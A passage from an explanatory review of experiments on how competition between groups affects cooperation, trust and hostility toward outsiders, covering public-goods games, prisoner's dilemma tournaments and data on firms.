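The students played ten rounds of each version and never met the same people again within a version, so they couldn't build a reputation or return favours. They earned 333 units on average with the contest and 251 without it. A group whose members each invest x earns 20 + x per head, so the students must have invested about 67% of their money with the contest and 26% without it. Investment fell from round to round in the standard game but stayed nearly constant in the contest.

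Concern for rank within the group can't explain this, because an investor falls behind each other group member by 1 unit in both versions. A player who cared only about rank would never invest. The contest changed the material incentive, as Hamilton's rule shows. For four strangers r is 1/4, and investing one unit has a cost c of 1. Without a contest, the group's gain b is 2, so rb − c is −0.5. With a contest, b is 4, two from the project and two from the rival group, so rb − c is 0. The contest increased b but left r unchanged, because the researchers formed the groups at random in both versions.

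Even so, investing only broke even, so a selfish player had no particular reason to invest two-thirds of the money. Puurtinen and Mappes think moral emotions contributed. In the contest, students saw the other members more as collaborators. They also reported more anger at members who gave less than they did (14 points higher on a scale of 100) and slightly more guilt about earning more than others (5 points). But many people may be generous when it costs them nothing, and the experiment did not test this with a treatment in which investing was free and there was no rival.

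### Rivalry or a shared goal

Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, designed treatments to separate the rival from the reward. In four online studies with 2,828 participants, they put people into groups of ten and gave each 30 units, worth a cent apiece. Participants decided once how much to contribute to a pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. There were up to four conditions:

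- **Control:** the group could win no prize.
- **Competition:** the group that contributed more than a rival group won 10 units per member, and the rival group won nothing.
- **Social threshold:** the group won the same prize if it beat what another group had contributed earlier, and this did not affect the other group.
- **Non-social threshold:** the group won the prize if it beat a randomly chosen number.

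Participants contributed the following shares of their money:

| | Control | Competition | Social threshold | Non-social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | – |
| Study 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| Study 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Study 4 | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Competition increased contributions by 13 to 18 percentage points, but so did giving groups a target without a rival. The combined data had an 80% chance of detecting an additional effect of about 5 points from competition, so any such effect is probably smaller than that.

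Jordan and colleagues argue that a threshold gives people a selfish reason to contribute, because their contribution may win the prize, but that reason is weak in this game. Contributing 5 more units costs a player 4 after their share of the return. This is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning 10 units by more than 40 percentage points, which one member out of ten can rarely do. In the fourth study, the prize was only the label "gold-star contributor", and contributions rose as much as they did for money. People seem to want to reach a shared goal even when they gain nothing from it. Jordan and colleagues suggest that this is a habit from everyday life, where winners usually gain status.

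Their explanation doesn't apply directly to Puurtinen and Mappes's contest, which had no threshold and where each additional unit brought the same gain however far ahead or behind the group was. A single decision among strangers for a few cents also can't show how people behave in a long-standing rivalry.

In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen had 94 participants in Nice play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing, so it lasted four rounds on average. Two cooperators earned 64 points between them, a cooperator and a defector 62, and two defectors 50. In the tournament, each pair learned at the end whether it had earned more than another pair, but there was no money for winning.

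In the first round of each game, 55% of players cooperated in the tournament and 39% in the control group (p = 0.033). The gap grew with experience, from 5 percentage points in the first quarter of the decisions to 22 in the last. Over all rounds, the cooperation rates were 36% and 31%, and the difference was not significant. In the tournament, fewer players always defected, and more used Grim, the strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and never cooperating again.

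Payments were the same in both treatments, so they can't explain this result. But a tournament also sets a goal, and no group had a goal without a rival, so the design can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the rivalry. The main statistical test accounts for repeated decisions by the same person but not for players influencing each other within a session, so with only three sessions per treatment, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Pseudocompetition among groups increases human cooperation in a public-goods game*, also found that groups cooperate more when they compete in name only.

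### Competition between firms

In the experiments with prizes, the researchers told players whom they had to beat, but outside the laboratory people must work this out for themselves, and they usually compete on several scales at once. Several of the laboratory experiments also relied on students. In markets, researchers can study working adults under competition that no researcher designed.

Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, asked whether competition between firms makes workers more cooperative. They measured cooperativeness by whether people say that others can generally be trusted, and they used three sets of data:

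- **US workers in 2004.** Among 614 workers, trust was higher in industries with more competition. Where the 50 largest firms had a share of sales 10 points lower, about 2 points more of the workers trusted others.
- **US banking reform.** From the 1970s on, states opened their banking markets at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust stayed level for about three years after a reform and then rose by an estimated 1.6 points a year.
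- **German workers from 2003 to 2013.** People who moved to a more competitive industry tended to become more trusting, and people who moved to a less competitive one tended to become less so. The average trust of those who stayed in the same industry hardly changed.

The first result could reflect other differences between industries. The second and third are stronger, because trust did not start rising before the reforms and increases in trust did not predict moves to more competitive industries.

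Francois and colleagues interpret this as support for cultural group selection, the idea that cooperative norms spread because groups that have them outcompete others. But the data don't show that firms with more trusting workers survive longer, or that other firms copy them. In the German data, the same individuals changed their answers within a few years. Darwinian Business, in *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018), quotes Oliver Scott Curry's objection that almost every theory of cooperation predicts more of it when the returns are greater. Tim Waring replied that human groups can undergo selection quickly because they pass on behaviour through culture. His reply explains how group selection could be fast enough, but not why these data should favour it over Curry's simpler explanation.

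Trust is also an uncertain measure of cooperation. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another. Players showed more trust both when they competed with other groups and when they competed with members of their own group, but competition within the group made them less trustworthy. If this holds for workers too, we can't tell from a rise in trust alone which kind of competition has increased.

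#### Learning what others do

Francois and colleagues also ran an experiment in Paris. In each round, paired players received 10 euros each and could contribute to a pot, which grew by half and was split equally between them. In the contest, a pair received its pot only if it had contributed at least as much as another pair. Players had a new partner in each of the 19 rounds.

Without the contest, the median contribution started at about 2 euros and fell below 1. With the contest, it started just under 5 euros and soon rose above 6. Afterwards, 67% of the players in the contest said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% of the others.

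The contest changed the incentives so much that any level of contribution is stable once all players have adopted it. If everyone else contributes 10 euros, a player who does the same ends the round with 15, while one who contributes nothing keeps 10 and gets no share of the pot. The experiment therefore can't separate rivalry from self-interest, but it provides evidence of how behaviour spreads. Players became more trusting after meeting generous partners, and equally so after facing generous rivals. Higher earnings can't explain this, because a rival's generosity reduced a player's own chance of being paid. Players seem to have learned that others were more cooperative than they had expected, and many then contributed more themselves.

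This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people's behaviour became more alike, but the behavioural correlation r did not increase. Each player met a new partner at random, so generous players were no more likely than others to meet generous ones. If everybody becomes more generous, the population average rises but r for a pair stays at 0.5. To test the effect of r in people, researchers would have to group players by their earlier behaviour and combine this with local and global prizes, as Griffin and her colleagues did with bacteria.

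Real competitors are also rarely equal. Francois and Sangnier (2021), in *Competition and Trust*, registered a follow-up experiment for 600 participants in which some groups would start with a 10% or 50% advantage or disadvantage. They expected a disadvantage to weaken the effect of competition on trust.

### Waste and hostility

More cooperation within groups doesn't always make people better off. If one pair in the Paris game contributes 6 euros each and the rival pair 7 each, the first pair loses its pot and each member ends with 4 euros, while each member of the other pair ends with 13.50. Together the four have 35 euros, 5 less than if nobody had contributed. In Puurtinen and Mappes's game, by contrast, the winners received what the losers lost, so investing always increased total earnings. Puurtinen and Mappes warn that real conflicts can follow either pattern, since trade may benefit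 both groups and war may ruin both. Stringhi and colleagues note that their players couldn't sabotage the rival pair, as competing departments or firms sometimes can.

Competition can also change how people feel about outsiders. Jordan and colleagues asked participants how happy they would be if a member of their own group or of another group won or lost money. Participants in all three conditions with a target cared more about their own group than those in the control condition did, but only competition made them care less about outsiders. Their regard for outsiders, measured as the difference between their happiness at a gain and at a loss, was 0.07 after competition, 0.17 in the control group and 0.16 when the target was a random number. Since a target without a rival increased contributions as much as competition did, Jordan and colleagues recommend such targets to organisations that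 want more cooperation.

Stuart West, in *The evolutionary benefits of cooperation*, points out that red and blue T-shirts can be enough to make people cooperate more with those wearing the same colour. He warns that leaders can exploit this by exaggerating a threat from another group.

Loyalty to a small group can reduce cooperation in a larger one even without a contest. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025), participants could invest in a project for everyone and, in some conditions, in one for their own subgroup. With this option, investment in the common project fell from 68% to 45% of decisions, and groups reached the common target 43% of the time instead of 71%. Total cooperation hardly changed, because participants moved their contributions to their own subgroup. They almost never invested in the other subgroup.
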